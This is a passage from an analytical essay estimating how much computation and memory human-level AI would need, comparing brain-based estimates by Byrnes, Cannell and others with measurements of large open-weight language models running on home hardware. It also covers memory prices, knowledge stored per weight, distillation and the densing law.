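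This saving requires knowing the brain's algorithm, which nobody does yet. The first way Byrnes says he could be wrong is that researchers might miss an important principle the brain uses and make up for it with brute force.

The Metaculus median of 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s is about 3,000 times Byrnes's bound. Byrnes found only one specific argument for such a high number in the Metaculus discussion, from the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who said he would be surprised if evolution had not brought the brain within a couple of orders of magnitude of the Landauer limit. Byrnes replied that a nerve fibre uses energy along its whole length to move a bit, without computing anything.

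Byrnes estimated memory separately. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, could probably be compressed to about 100 GB, and he guessed that it held 100 times as much knowledge of words, facts and gossip as any person. A person's share of such knowledge would then take up about 1 GB. Knowledge of this kind occupies roughly a tenth of the cortex, so the whole cortex would hold about 10 GB. As a check, someone who permanently stored 100 bits every second for 25 years would also accumulate about 10 GB.

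Ten gigabytes spread over 10^14 synapses is less than a thousandth of a bit per synapse. Byrnes suggests that the brain needs so many synapses because they compute as well as store information, so a fact used in a thousand calculations may need a thousand synapses. Each of the hundreds of thousands of small patches in the visual cortex probably learns to detect edges separately, whereas a computer can store one edge detector and use it everywhere.

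The RTX 4090 could read 10 GB a hundred times per second, which Byrnes thought was very likely fast enough for thinking at human speed. He was therefore 75% confident that the card could run human-level AI at that speed. He was 85% confident that a high-end gaming PC sold in 2033 could run it at a fifth of human speed or better.

### Does the corrected memory figure fit?

In June 2024 Byrnes withdrew his 10 GB estimate after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, an American savant who reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books almost word for word. The compressed text of those books might take up only 3 GB, but Peek also learned phone books, which are harder to compress. Byrnes was now comfortable saying only "less than 100 GB". He kept his 75% estimate because, he said, he had already allowed for such errors.

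The correction seems more important than that, because 10 GB fits easily into the card's 24 GB, but 100 GB would fill more than four cards. A gaming PC could hold the other 76 GB in its main memory, but the connection to the graphics card carries only about 32 GB per second, so reading all 100 GB once would take more than two seconds.

Byrnes's best defence is that people don't consult everything they know at once. Someone can look at a painting and not notice that it resembles a friend's old drawing until the friend mentions it. Most memories seem to go unused until something prompts them, so an AI might also need to read only a small part of its memory for each thought, as a mixture-of-experts model does. Also, 100 GB is an upper limit, so the data could still fit on the card.

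If it is close to 100 GB, a laptop with 128 GB of shared memory would have one advantage over the RTX 4090, because the laptop could hold all of it in memory and read it about six times per second. However, the laptop does less arithmetic.

### Cannell's thousand GPUs

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and computer hardware, thinks an AI has to store the synapses themselves. In *Brain Efficiency* he estimates that a single GPU from 2021 has the computing power to run a brain-sized network at the brain's speed, but less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold it. At 5 bits for each of 10^14 synapses, the network takes up about 60 terabytes, which would fill roughly 800 data-center GPUs with 80 GB each, or 2,600 RTX 4090s. The thousand or so data-center GPUs needed to hold the network could run a thousand copies of the mind at once, which would help a company with many customers but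 not someone who wants to run one at home.

Cannell, commenting on Byrnes's post, gave a lower number, 100 RTX 4090s, based on how fast the cards can read memory. Running a single mind would require reading about one byte from memory for each operation, or 10^14 bytes per second, and one card can read 10^12. He also thought the 10^14 FLOP/s figure was misleading. GPUs are fast at multiplying full tables of numbers, but most possible connections in the brain don't exist, so most of a GPU's operations would be multiplications by zero, and it would need about 10^17 FLOP/s.

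Cannell accepts that the brain's knowledge might compress to far less than its synapses could hold, but he objects that compact storage requires more computation. For example, a program that stores a 3D scene compactly in a neural network has to run the whole network to work out a single point, whereas it could look up the point directly in a larger, less compact data structure.

Byrnes used GPT-3 to test whether the brain saves computation by using so many synapses. If it does, it should do more thinking per operation than GPT-3. He estimated that one thought takes a tenth of the cortex 0.3 seconds, or 3 × 10^12 FLOP, and that one forward and backward pass through GPT-3 takes 3 × 10^11 FLOP, which would make GPT-3 ten times as efficient. But at the usual six operations per weight, the pass takes about 10^12 FLOP, so GPT-3's advantage is only threefold. Cannell used a lower figure for the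 brain and found the two roughly equal. The comparison shows no sign that the brain saves much computation, but it depends on GPT-3's output being worth as much as a human thought.

The language models built since then support Byrnes's view on storage. *Hostages* (2026) puts the largest artificial networks at 10^11 to 10^12 weights, 100 to 10,000 times fewer than the brain's synapses, yet such models store far more facts than any person knows. Storing knowledge evidently doesn't require a weight for every synapse. Learning to do something new might require that many, and Cannell and Byrnes disagree about whether it does. At 4 bits each, 10^12 weights still fill 500 GB, more than any device in the earlier table can hold.

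### Is the brain near the limits of efficiency?

Cannell also claims that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the best energy efficiency possible for its size. Yudkowsky had estimated that about a millionfold improvement was possible. If Cannell is right, a 4-watt phone without reversible computing could at best barely match the brain.

Cannell argues that a bit needs up to about one electronvolt of energy to survive random thermal motion reliably, around 50 times the Landauer minimum. He treats a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and assumes that a signal must use energy in this range at every tile. This gives 10 to 100 femtojoules (thousand-trillionths of a joule) per bit per millimetre, close to what wires in real chips use. For the brain's wiring, the total comes to 0.1 to 1 watt. He estimates about the same for the synapses, and takes the brain's total power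 as 10 watts.

*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* names four winners of a 2023 prize contest to check the argument, including Byrnes, Ege Erdil and the pseudonymous spxtr. Spxtr worked out an example Erdil had suggested, a commercial coaxial cable 100 metres long that loses 0.9 watts while carrying up to 160 billion bits per second. That is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of Cannell's minimum. Byrnes explained that the tile model fails because when the voltage rises at one end of a short wire, it rises almost at once along the whole wire, so the wire isn't copying a bit from tile to tile.

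The fourth winner, DaemonicSigil, raised further objections in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*. The contest's organizer, who had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, came to think the tile model "likely invalid". The cable example seems to rule out a physical minimum as large as Cannell proposed, but it doesn't show how much more efficient a brain could be.

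Cannell's point about memory still holds, because it depends on how engineers build chips today. He calculates that reading a brain-sized network from a GPU's memory 100 times per second would take about 300 kilowatts. At the 5 picojoules per bit that Ho and colleagues report for current memory, it would take 500 kilowatts. Brains avoid this by keeping each synapse's information at the synapse and sending only the neurons' signals over long distances.

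Byrnes doubts that energy matters much, since a machine using 1,000 times the brain's power would cost only about $2 an hour in electricity. That is true for a company with a data center, but the machine would need 20 kilowatts, 11 times what an ordinary American wall circuit can supply. A personal device running at home can therefore be at most about 90 times less efficient than the brain.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

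Newer estimates have not settled on a lower number. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s and raises it by one to two orders of magnitude because the brain is so efficient. It allows a further factor of 100 either way. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) adopts 10^16, but cites estimates from 10^15 to 10^17 and says the question "has no canonical answer". It puts the brain's memory at 10^15 bytes, 10,000 times Byrnes's corrected limit.

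*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gets the highest figures by assuming that every neuron updates 1,000 to 2,000 times per second, the fastest it could fire. Real neurons average about one spike per second or less, so a program that computed only when a neuron fired would need at least 1,000 times fewer operations.

The last column of the table divides each estimate by the RTX 4090's standard speed and ignores memory.

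| Source | FLOP/s | RTX 4090 cards |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, upper bound | 10^14 | About 1 |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10^15 | 12 |
| *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* | 10^16 | 120 |
| *GATE*, central estimate | 3 × 10^16 | 380 |
| Cannell, with most connections empty | 10^17 | 1,200 |
| Metaculus median | 3 × 10^17 | 3,600 |
| *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* | 9 × 10^16 to 1.7 × 10^18 | 1,000 to 21,000 |

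*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) identifies memory capacity and the speed of connections between chips as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammal brains, ahead of raw processing power. This supports Cannell on copying brains, but an AI that works differently from a brain may not have the same bottlenecks.

We can still only guess how much worse known algorithms are than the brain's. Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, drew on Carlsmith's work for a 2020 forecast of when human-level AI would arrive. She assumed that machine learning was about 300 times less efficient than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. Multiplying Carlsmith's 10^15 by 300 happens to give the Metaculus median. *Open Thread 422* (2026) relays a criticism from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, who said Cotra had relied on comparisons such as kidneys with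 dialysis machines and leaves with solar panels. He argued that these would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later, whatever the state of machine learning.

According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander's review of her forecast, better algorithms made training about three times as efficient each year, whereas she had assumed about 1.3 times. Alexander thinks her comparison with the brain has held up well and that this error was the main reason her predicted dates were too late.

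### What evolution supplied

A newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Some researchers conclude that it contains a great deal of finely tuned machinery, as if it had already learned from millions of lifetimes. On this view, AI would need far more computation than a brain until programmers reproduced all of that machinery.

Byrnes replies in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that the brain's design has to fit into the human genome, which holds less than 1 GB of information. Little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, and people invented farming, science and rockets with brains that hadn't evolved for any of them. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, which suggests to him that most of its abilities come from one fairly simple learning algorithm.

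The size of the genome limits how complicated the brain's design can be, but not how hard that design is to find, just as a short password can take a very long time to guess. Byrnes concedes that researchers have not discovered how the cortex works despite decades of study, and he expects the discovery to require a different kind of AI from today's language models.

The objection matters less for a home user, because any repeat of evolution's search would fall to the AI's developer. The result of that search would add less than a gigabyte to the finished program's storage needs.

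### Learning for 20 years

Growing up takes a human engineer about 20 times as much computation as a year's work. Karnofsky's equivalent ratio for AI, which compares training with a year of running, is several hundred million. The ratio for the 27-billion-weight model described earlier is between these, at about 140,000 if the model runs at ten tokens per second.

Part of the difference is how much material each learner needs. *Hostages* estimates that a person encounters 10^8 to 10^9 words by adulthood, whereas developers train the largest models on about 10^13 words or tokens.

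Byrnes claimed in 2025 that one gaming GPU would probably be enough to train human-level AI from scratch as well as to run it. If an RTX 4090 ran such an AI at human speed, it would need 20 years to match 20 years of human learning. Byrnes guesses at a 100-fold saving, which would cut this to about ten weeks. He also predicts that the new kind of AI will need a thousandth of the training computation that language models needed in 2022. Google's PaLM, one of the largest models of that year, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and a thousandth of that would take the card about a year.

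Carl Shulman, a researcher whom Byrnes cites, has a different explanation for the human ratio. By the rules developers use to balance a language model's size against its training, a network as large as the brain should learn for millions of years. People die long before that, so evolution produced a very large network with very little training. Byrnes sees some truth in this but doubts it is most of the explanation, partly because people's skills level off with practice much sooner than these rules imply.

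Cannell argues, much as Shulman does, that a brain can form synapses easily but has little time to learn, while AI developers have plenty of text but little memory on each chip, so they train smaller networks for longer. If so, an AI that learned as quickly as a person would need a network far too large for a gaming card, and a model small enough to run at home would still need the long training that only a data center can provide.

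## Measurements of what personal devices can run

Cannell's main objection to running a brain-sized network on a gaming PC was that the network would not fit in memory. Memory is also the main limit on the language models that people run at home today. Two short formulas show how large a model a device can hold and how fast the device can run it.

### How much memory a model needs

A model needs

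weights × bytes per weight + working memory for the text in hand.

At 4 bits, or half a byte, per weight, a model with 32 billion weights takes 16 GB before any working memory.

The formula is accurate at ordinary precision but less accurate for heavily compressed models. Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed versions of open-weight models, wrote *GLM-5.2*, a guide to running one with 744 billion weights. At 16 bits the formula gives 1.49 terabytes (TB), and the real files take 1.51 TB. At 2 bits it gives 186 GB, but Unsloth's version needs 245 GB because it keeps the most important layers at 8 or 16 bits. Even so, the 2-bit version's most likely next token matches the original's only about 82% of the time. Unsloth considers its 4-bit version nearly lossless.

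Working memory stores numbers computed from each earlier token, so that the model doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for every new token. A typical 32-billion-weight model has 64 layers and stores about 2,000 numbers per layer for each token. At 16 bits per number, that is about 0.26 MB per token, or 8.4 GB for a conversation of 32,000 tokens (roughly 24,000 words). With its weights, the model then needs about 24.4 GB, which fits on an RTX 5090 but not on an RTX 4090. The software that runs the model also uses memory. A post on Nvidia's developer forum, *DeepSeekV4-Flash hybrid quant, 1x DGX Spark*, describes a model whose files total about 85 GB but which uses about 110 GB of memory when running.

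### How fast it can run

Because the chip reads weights from memory for every token, its top speed is

memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token.

An RTX 5090 reads about 1.8 TB per second, so it can run the 32-billion-weight model at no more than about 110 tokens per second. In a 32,000-token conversation, it must also read the working memory, which lowers the limit to about 74.

A simple test of the formula is to store each weight in fewer bits while keeping the arithmetic the same. JustVugg's *colibri* documents a program for running very large models on ordinary computers. On a server processor without a graphics card, JustVugg ran a Qwen model with 27 billion weights at 2.1 tokens per second with 8-bit weights and 3.45 with 4-bit weights, so halving the bytes made the model about 1.6 times as fast.

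The largest open models are far too large for a gaming card. M4, which the Chinese company MiniMax launched in December 2026, has 2.74 trillion weights and uses 66 billion of them for each token. At 4 bits per weight, it takes up about 1.4 TB. That is too much for the memory of any device in the earlier table, but it fits on a 2 TB solid-state drive. The computer would then have to read 33 GB of weights from the drive for each token. A fast drive reads about 10 GB per second, so each token would take 3.3 seconds and a 500-word answer more than half an hour.

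Keeping the most frequently used weights in main memory would speed this up, but real drives often fall short of their advertised speed. JustVugg's documentation lists about 9.4 seconds per token for Kimi K3, a similar model with 2.8 trillion weights, with the drive reading 6.3 GB per second. Local Model Watch's *MiniMax-M4* (2026) reported on December 4 that MiniMax had promised M4's weights but not yet published them, so nobody outside the company could try the model at home in its first days.

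The table applies the speed formula to different kinds of storage. The last two columns give the maximum tokens per second at 4 bits per weight.

| Where the weights are | GB read per second | 32-billion-weight model | MiniMax-M4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast solid-state drive | 10 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| iPhone 17 Pro | 77 | Too large | Too large |
| Main memory of a typical gaming PC | 96 | 6 | Too large |
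| MacBook Pro, largest configuration | About 600 | 38 | Too large |
| RTX 5090 card | 1,800 | 110 | Too large |
| Server with 12 memory channels | 460 | 29 | 14 |

For comparison, an average typist produces a little under one token per second, and most people read at about five.

### Colibrì: a 744-billion-weight model on a laptop

In July 2026 vforno, the developer of Colibrì, announced the program in a *Show HN* post on Hacker News. It runs GLM-5.2 on a 12-core laptop with 25 GB of memory and no graphics card, although the model takes up about 380 GB at 4 bits per weight.

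This is possible because GLM-5.2 is a mixture-of-experts model. About 17 billion of its weights take part in every token, and Colibrì keeps those in memory, where they fill 9.9 GB. The rest belong to "experts", blocks of about 19 megabytes each, which stay on the drive. The model has 75 layers with 256 experts each and uses eight per layer for any one token, a figure given in *GLM-5.3 for colibrì (int4-gs64)* for a newer model of the same size. Each token therefore requires

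75 × 8 × 19 megabytes ≈ 11 GB

from the drive. The laptop managed 0.05 to 0.1 tokens per second, which is what the formula predicts for a drive that reads about 1 GB per second or less. In an eight-hour night it could write about 2,000 words at best.

In the comments on the post, walrus01 thought this was too slow to be much use, but said that a model running at one token per second could do useful work overnight. Another commenter pointed out that several companies offered the same model free online at far higher speeds. The developer only aimed to get it working "at all costs, even slowly".

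By November JustVugg had collected measurements from a range of machines:

| Machine | Model | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop with 25 GB of memory | GLM-5.2 (744 billion weights) | 0.05–0.1 |
| Ryzen AI Max+ computer with 128 GB | GLM-5.2 | 1.8 |
| PC with six RTX 5090 cards | GLM-5.2 | 9 |
| Desktop with 32 GB, no graphics card | DeepSeek V4 Flash (284 billion) | 0.9 |
| PC with 62 GB and a 24 GB card | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next at 2 bits (176 billion) | 56 |
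| Same PC | Inkling-2-Mini at 4 bits (26 billion) | 41 |

The 176-billion-weight model runs so quickly because, at 2 bits per weight, the parts it needs for each token fit in the PC's memory and graphics card. Six RTX 5090s together hold only about half of GLM-5.2 at 4 bits per weight, but 9 tokens per second is still low for such expensive hardware. The formula gives an upper limit, and software can fall well short of it.

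### DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on one gaming card

In December 2026 the startup Axel Labs ran a model of about the same size at a comfortable speed with a single RTX 4090 (*Unmodified 748B DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on one RTX 4090*, 2026). The model's files take up 510 GB, over 20 times the card's memory, so the company kept most of the weights in the computer's main memory. The program used about 500 GB of main memory, and the computer had an AMD EPYC 9534 server processor.

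Axel Labs asked the model for an animated drawing of a pelican on a bicycle. After a wait of 4.5 seconds, it produced 6,862 tokens at an average of 79 per second. On 18 shorter writing and coding requests, it averaged 43 tokens per second. In a third test, it correctly found three values in a log of about 128,000 tokens, but took 197 seconds to read the log before it began to answer. Reading a long prompt involves far more arithmetic than producing one token, so the card's limited computing power matters more during reading.

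The speed formula explains most of this. The model uses 16 billion weights for each token it generates, according to the software company Helix. Most are stored at 4 bits, so the processor must read roughly 8 GB from memory per token. Its 12 memory channels can deliver about 460 GB per second, enough for about 58 tokens per second.

The pelican drawing exceeded that figure, probably in part because the graphics card held some of the weights and could read them faster. Another reason is a component, described in vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, that guesses the next five tokens. The main model checks the guesses together, so a single pass through the weights can yield several tokens. Drawing code is repetitive and easy to guess, which may be why the pelican was generated faster than the shorter requests. Axel Labs counts "committed" tokens, which suggests its program guesses ahead in this way.

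Colibrì ran the same model at 0.21 to 0.24 tokens per second on a server that could hold about two-thirds of the experts in memory. Axel Labs's program was roughly 200 times as fast on its shorter requests. Much of that difference probably comes from the time Colibrì spent fetching experts from a drive. Axel Labs has not released its program. Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026) notes that the company did not compare it with other software on the same machine or give figures for cost or power.

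The processor and the card are together rated at 730 watts, so an ordinary wall circuit can power the machine. The price is a bigger obstacle. *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market* (Burke, Williams and Thang, 2026) reports 512 GB of server memory on sale for $23,811. A similar set once cost $4,200.

This model can also run on cheaper hardware. Downing (2026), in *Lawyer’s $9,450 private AI server of 12 used Nvidia V100s*, reports up to 184 tokens per second on code from a machine built out of old data-center GPUs. At full load, though, 12 V100s would draw about 3,000 watts, more than an American wall circuit supplies.

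About 196 billion of the model's 748 billion weights form a lookup table for short phrases, and each token needs only a few rows of it. Unsloth's *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* explains that the table can stay on a drive, which reduces the memory needed at 4 bits to about 305 GB. Unsloth's smallest version needs 122 GB plus some overhead, so a laptop with 128 GB can barely hold it. A 140 GB version ranks the same token first as the original 88% of the time.

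### Hardware prices and the memory shortage

For decades, people who could not afford enough memory could wait a few years for the price to fall. The table shows how Nvidia's top gaming cards have changed since 2020, based on the company's specifications and launch prices. The last row uses the September 2026 price of about $5,000.

| Card | Price | Memory per $1,000 | Billion FLOP/s per dollar | Billion FLOP/s per watt |
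|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 (2020) | $1,499 | 16 GB | 24 | 102 |
| RTX 4090 (2022) | $1,599 | 15 GB | 52 | 184 |
| RTX 5090 (2025) | $1,999 | 16 GB | 52 | 182 |
| RTX 5090 in September 2026 | $5,000 | 6 GB | 21 | 182 |

Energy efficiency in standard arithmetic rose 1.8-fold between the first card and the last. It would have risen about threefold if it had followed the trend that Ho and colleagues found, a doubling every 2.7 years. The RTX 5090 improved more in ways that suit AI. It has 78% more memory bandwidth than the RTX 4090 and adds circuits for 4-bit arithmetic. But a dollar bought no more graphics memory in 2025 than in 2020, and by late 2026 it bought less than half as much.

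The price of ordinary memory has risen even faster. Burke and colleagues found that a 64 GB kit for a desktop PC went from $240 to between $1,300 and $1,400 in the year to September 2026. Solid-state drives with 2 TB of storage, large enough to hold a model like M4, more than doubled in price. A basic laptop memory chip reached $27.50 in October, its nineteenth monthly record in a row (Rojas, 2026, *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October*).

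The main cause is demand from AI data centers. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, which make nearly all of the world's advanced memory, have redirected much of their supply from consumers to AI companies. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites the research firm Counterpoint, which found that revenue from DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, rose 369% in a year while shipments grew only about 4%. The average price must therefore have risen about 4.5-fold. In October, Hale (2026) reported in *The RAMpocalypse has led global PC shipments to drop 20 percent* that global PC shipments had fallen 20% over 12 months.

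Forecasters disagree about how long the memory shortage will last. The research firm TrendForce expects prices to stabilize in 2027 and fall in 2028, while memory makers expect a longer shortage (Morales, 2026, *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*). Intel's chief executive reportedly predicted that it would last two to three more years (TechRadar, *Can the RAM crisis get any worse?*).

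### Why a data center is cheaper per answer

AI companies can outbid home users for memory partly because many customers share each gigabyte. When the RTX 5090 runs the 32-billion-weight model, it takes 8.9 milliseconds to read the weights and 0.6 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token. If 14 people used the card at once, it could read each weight once for all of them, and the arithmetic would still take slightly less time than the reading. The card would then produce 14 tokens in about the time it now takes to produce one, if it had enough working memory for 14 conversations.

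Home machines can handle a few requests at once. In the Nvidia forum thread *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, a user who ran three simultaneous requests on a small desktop system got 22 tokens per second for each, or 66 in total, but a fourth request made the performance erratic. Umans, a company that sells access to the same model from data centers, reports in its post *DeepSeek V4 Flash* about 600 tokens per second for a single user and 95,000 for one fully occupied server, which is about 160 times as much.

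Mixture-of-experts models widen this advantage. For each token, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses six of the 384 experts in each layer, plus one that every token shares. Someone running it at home must store all 384. With 64 users, each expert handles only one token at a time on average, so there is little sharing. With several thousand users, each reading of an expert's weights serves dozens of people.

DeepSeek charges $0.60 per million output tokens for V4.1-Flash outside peak hours and twice that at peak, according to Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*. At 43 tokens per second, the Axel Labs machine could generate 3.7 million tokens a day, which DeepSeek would sell for $2.22 off-peak. It would have to run day and night for 29 years to generate tokens worth $23,811, the price of its memory alone. If the machine drew 500 watts, its electricity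 would cost about $2.16 a day at 18 cents per kilowatt-hour, nearly as much as the tokens are worth.

The lawyer's server does better, since at top speed it could generate tokens worth its $9,450 price in a little under three years, before counting electricity. But one person rarely keeps a machine busy around the clock, whereas a data center can fill idle hours with other customers' work.

Some people are willing to pay more or wait longer to keep their data at home. In the Hacker News discussion of Colibrì, the commenter walrus01 thought many users would accept 1 to 10 tokens per second rather than send all their work to an outside company. The commenter added that others want models without the usual restrictions, to discuss topics that a paid service would refuse or might ban them for raising.

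## Experiments on how much ability fits in a small model

The largest open-weight models need hardware that few people can afford, so human-level AI would reach homes sooner if a smaller model could do the same work. Nobody knows how small such a model could be. Researchers have measured how many facts a model can store per weight, and how quickly the model size and cost needed to reach a given test score have fallen. So far, reasoning has been much easier to fit into small models than factual knowledge.

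### How many facts fit in a model

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured knowledge by inventing it. They made up as many as 20 million people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer, all picked at random. The employer determined the city where the person worked. Because the researchers knew how many options each choice had, they could count the information exactly. There are about 2.1 × 10^14 possible biographies, so each contains

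log₂(2.1 × 10^14) ≈ 47.6 bits,

not counting the name. They wrote the biographies out in varied sentences, trained language models on them from scratch, and calculated from the models' predictions how many bits each had learned. Models with between 1 million and 500 million weights reached about 2 bits per weight and never more than 2.3. This required about 1,000 exposures to each fact during training. With 100 exposures, capacity fell to about 1 bit. The models could also learn to answer questions about the people, so they had stored more than the wording.

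Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on strings of 64 tokens, each picked at random from 2,048 possibilities, so a string contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Random strings have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. The amount stored is therefore the total information in the strings minus the bits still needed to encode them with the model's help. As the researchers added strings, this amount levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

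The two figures differ partly because Morris and colleagues counted every bit of an exact sequence, while Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the facts, even though their models also had to learn the sentences around them. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) adapted the method of Morris and colleagues to random labels and got only about 0.8 bits per weight, so the result depends on the task and the training. The table applies these measurements to a model with 30 billion weights.

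| Measurement | Bits per weight | Capacity of 30 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, random strings | 3.6 | 13.5 GB |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 7.5 GB |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | 1 | 3.8 GB |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, random labels | 0.8 | 3 GB |

For usable knowledge, the most relevant figure is 2 bits per weight. At that rate, the model could store the details of about 1.3 billion invented people, or more than four times the knowledge that Allen-Zhu and Li estimate English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks contain together. Storing Byrnes's original figure of 10 GB for a person's memory would take 40 billion weights, and his revised limit of 100 GB would take 400 billion.

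Real models probably use their capacity less well. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, capacity for the useful facts fell to a twentieth of its level without junk. When a special token marked the useful text, as a website's name would mark its pages, capacity fell only by half.

### Newer models reason better but recall no more

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested factual recall in models that people use, with 1,400 questions about facts such as the year a museum opened or the specialty of a little-known computer scientist. Among open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score.

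Li compared 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, and found that newer ones scored almost no better than older ones of the same size. On GPQA Diamond, however, a set of graduate-level science questions that require reasoning, the scores of models of a given size rose by about 2 percentage points a month.

Li's explanation is that a better-trained model can do the same reasoning with fewer weights, but it cannot deduce an arbitrary fact. If a museum could have opened in any of 500 years, a model needs about 9 bits to store the correct year, however well it reasons.

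The paper warrants caution because Li produced it with AI agents in about four days and later admitted posting it too early. An independent check, *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, judged 9% of the questions ambiguous or wrong and found that the code did not follow the paper's stated scoring rule. Correcting both problems reduced Li's estimates for the largest closed models from around 10 trillion weights to around 1.5 trillion. But the flat trend in factual recall held in every check, including separate comparisons within each developer's models. Li has since revised the paper.

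It is less certain that the flat trend reflects a physical limit on storage. Developers may have little reason to train models on obscure facts, in which case small models could have unused room for them.

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token, but it needs all of them to store knowledge. Li found that a model's total number of weights predicted its recall better than the number used for each token. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, an ordinary model stored only 1.3 times as much knowledge as a 32-expert model of the same total size, even though the 32-expert model used less than 9% of its weights at a time. A mixture-of-experts model therefore gives a home user more knowledge than an ordinary model that runs at the same speed.

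### What compression loses

Quantization can remove facts before it noticeably harms ordinary writing. Allen-Zhu and Li found that storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 did not reduce how much their models knew, but storing it in 4 bits cut capacity from 2 bits of knowledge per weight to 0.7. With 15 GB of memory, a home user could run a model with 30 billion weights at 4 bits or 15 billion at 8 bits. By these figures, the larger model would store 2.6 GB of facts and the smaller one 3.8 GB.

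This seems to conflict with Unsloth's description of its 4-bit models as nearly lossless, but the two tests measure different kinds of damage. Unsloth checks how often the compressed model and the original rank the same next token first. Few tokens in ordinary text depend on an obscure fact, so a model could lose many such facts and still score well. Allen-Zhu and Li also filled their models to capacity before compressing them. Commercial models may have spare capacity, and newer compression methods may do less damage.

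Distillation has worked well for mathematics. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model with 32 billion weights on worked solutions from R1, its reasoning model with 671 billion weights. The small model solved 72.6% of the problems in a 2024 American school mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. When DeepSeek instead trained a 32-billion-weight model by trial and error, that model solved 47%. A small model can learn from every token of a large model's worked solution, whereas with trial and error the only feedback may be whether the final answer was right.

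Through distillation, a small model can learn a large model's way of solving problems without acquiring most of its knowledge. Distillation doesn't increase the number of facts that 32 billion weights can store.

### Looking facts up and thinking for longer

A small model can make up for some missing knowledge by looking it up. English Wikipedia had about 4.5 billion words in early 2024, or roughly 27 GB of plain text. That fits on any modern laptop's drive, so the search doesn't need an internet connection. Drive space is much cheaper than graphics memory, and the computer has to read only the relevant passages. Li cites a 2023 study in which models given retrieved text could answer questions about obscure subjects that they got wrong from memory.

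The retrieved text still takes up working memory. Twenty pages of 500 words each would use about 3.5 GB in the typical 32-billion-weight model described earlier. A more serious problem is that the model must know enough to search for the right thing and judge what it finds. A doctor can look up the dose of a drug, but has to suspect a disease before looking up its treatment. Search therefore seems a better substitute for isolated facts than for the background knowledge that lets an expert notice what matters.

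Longer reasoning improves a model's factual answers only slightly, because it can help the model retrieve facts it has stored but can't supply facts it never learned. Li compared 30 models with and without step-by-step thinking, and thinking raised their scores on the factual questions by an average of 2.3 percentage points. The benefit was largest for moderately obscure facts and disappeared for the most obscure.

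On problems that require reasoning, a small model can partly make up for its size by reasoning for longer. An RTX 5090 running a 32-billion-weight model at its maximum of about 110 tokens per second would take four and a half minutes to produce 30,000 tokens of reasoning. A user might accept that wait for a hard problem, but not for routine tasks such as answering each email.

### The densing law

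Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, estimated how fast the size needed for a given score is falling. They defined a model's capability density as

effective number of weights ÷ actual number of weights.

A model's effective number of weights is the number a reference model would need to get the same score. The estimate uses two curves fitted to results from a series of small reference models trained for the purpose. The first estimates how well a reference model of a given size predicts correct answers, and the second converts that into a test score. A model with 3 billion weights that scores as well as a 6-billion-weight reference model has a density of 2.

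They applied this to 29 open-weight models and five benchmarks covering general knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. The highest density at each date, ρ, followed

ln ρ = At + B,

with t in days and A about 0.007. Density therefore doubled every ln 2 ÷ 0.007 ≈ 99 days, or 3.3 months. For example, MiniCPM-1 matched Mistral-7B four months after its release with about 35% as many weights. Li cites a 2025 estimate of about 3.5 months.

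If the trend continued, a home model with 30 billion weights would match today's trillion-weight models in about 17 months. But it can't continue indefinitely, because after five years the same performance would take only 3.4 million weights, which at 2 bits each could store less than a megabyte of facts. The trend must eventually stop for any test that requires much knowledge, and Li's results suggest that it never held for obscure facts.

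Some of the measured gain may come from training models for longer. Xiao and colleagues calculated effective size using reference models trained on 1 trillion tokens, so a model trained on 15 trillion can count as denser without a better design. Longer training still helps home users, because the developer pays for it. The measured gain helps them less if it comes from training models for well-known benchmarks, or from test questions leaking into the training text. The largest reference model had only 0.8 billion weights, so effective sizes above that are extrapolations.

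Xiao and colleagues also found that models made by distilling larger ones, or pruning them (removing some of their weights), usually had lower density than the originals. DeepSeek's later success with mathematics shows that this does not always hold, at least for a narrow skill.

### The falling price of a given score

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured cost instead of size. They combined the prices companies charged between April 2024 and November 2025 with the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 per year.

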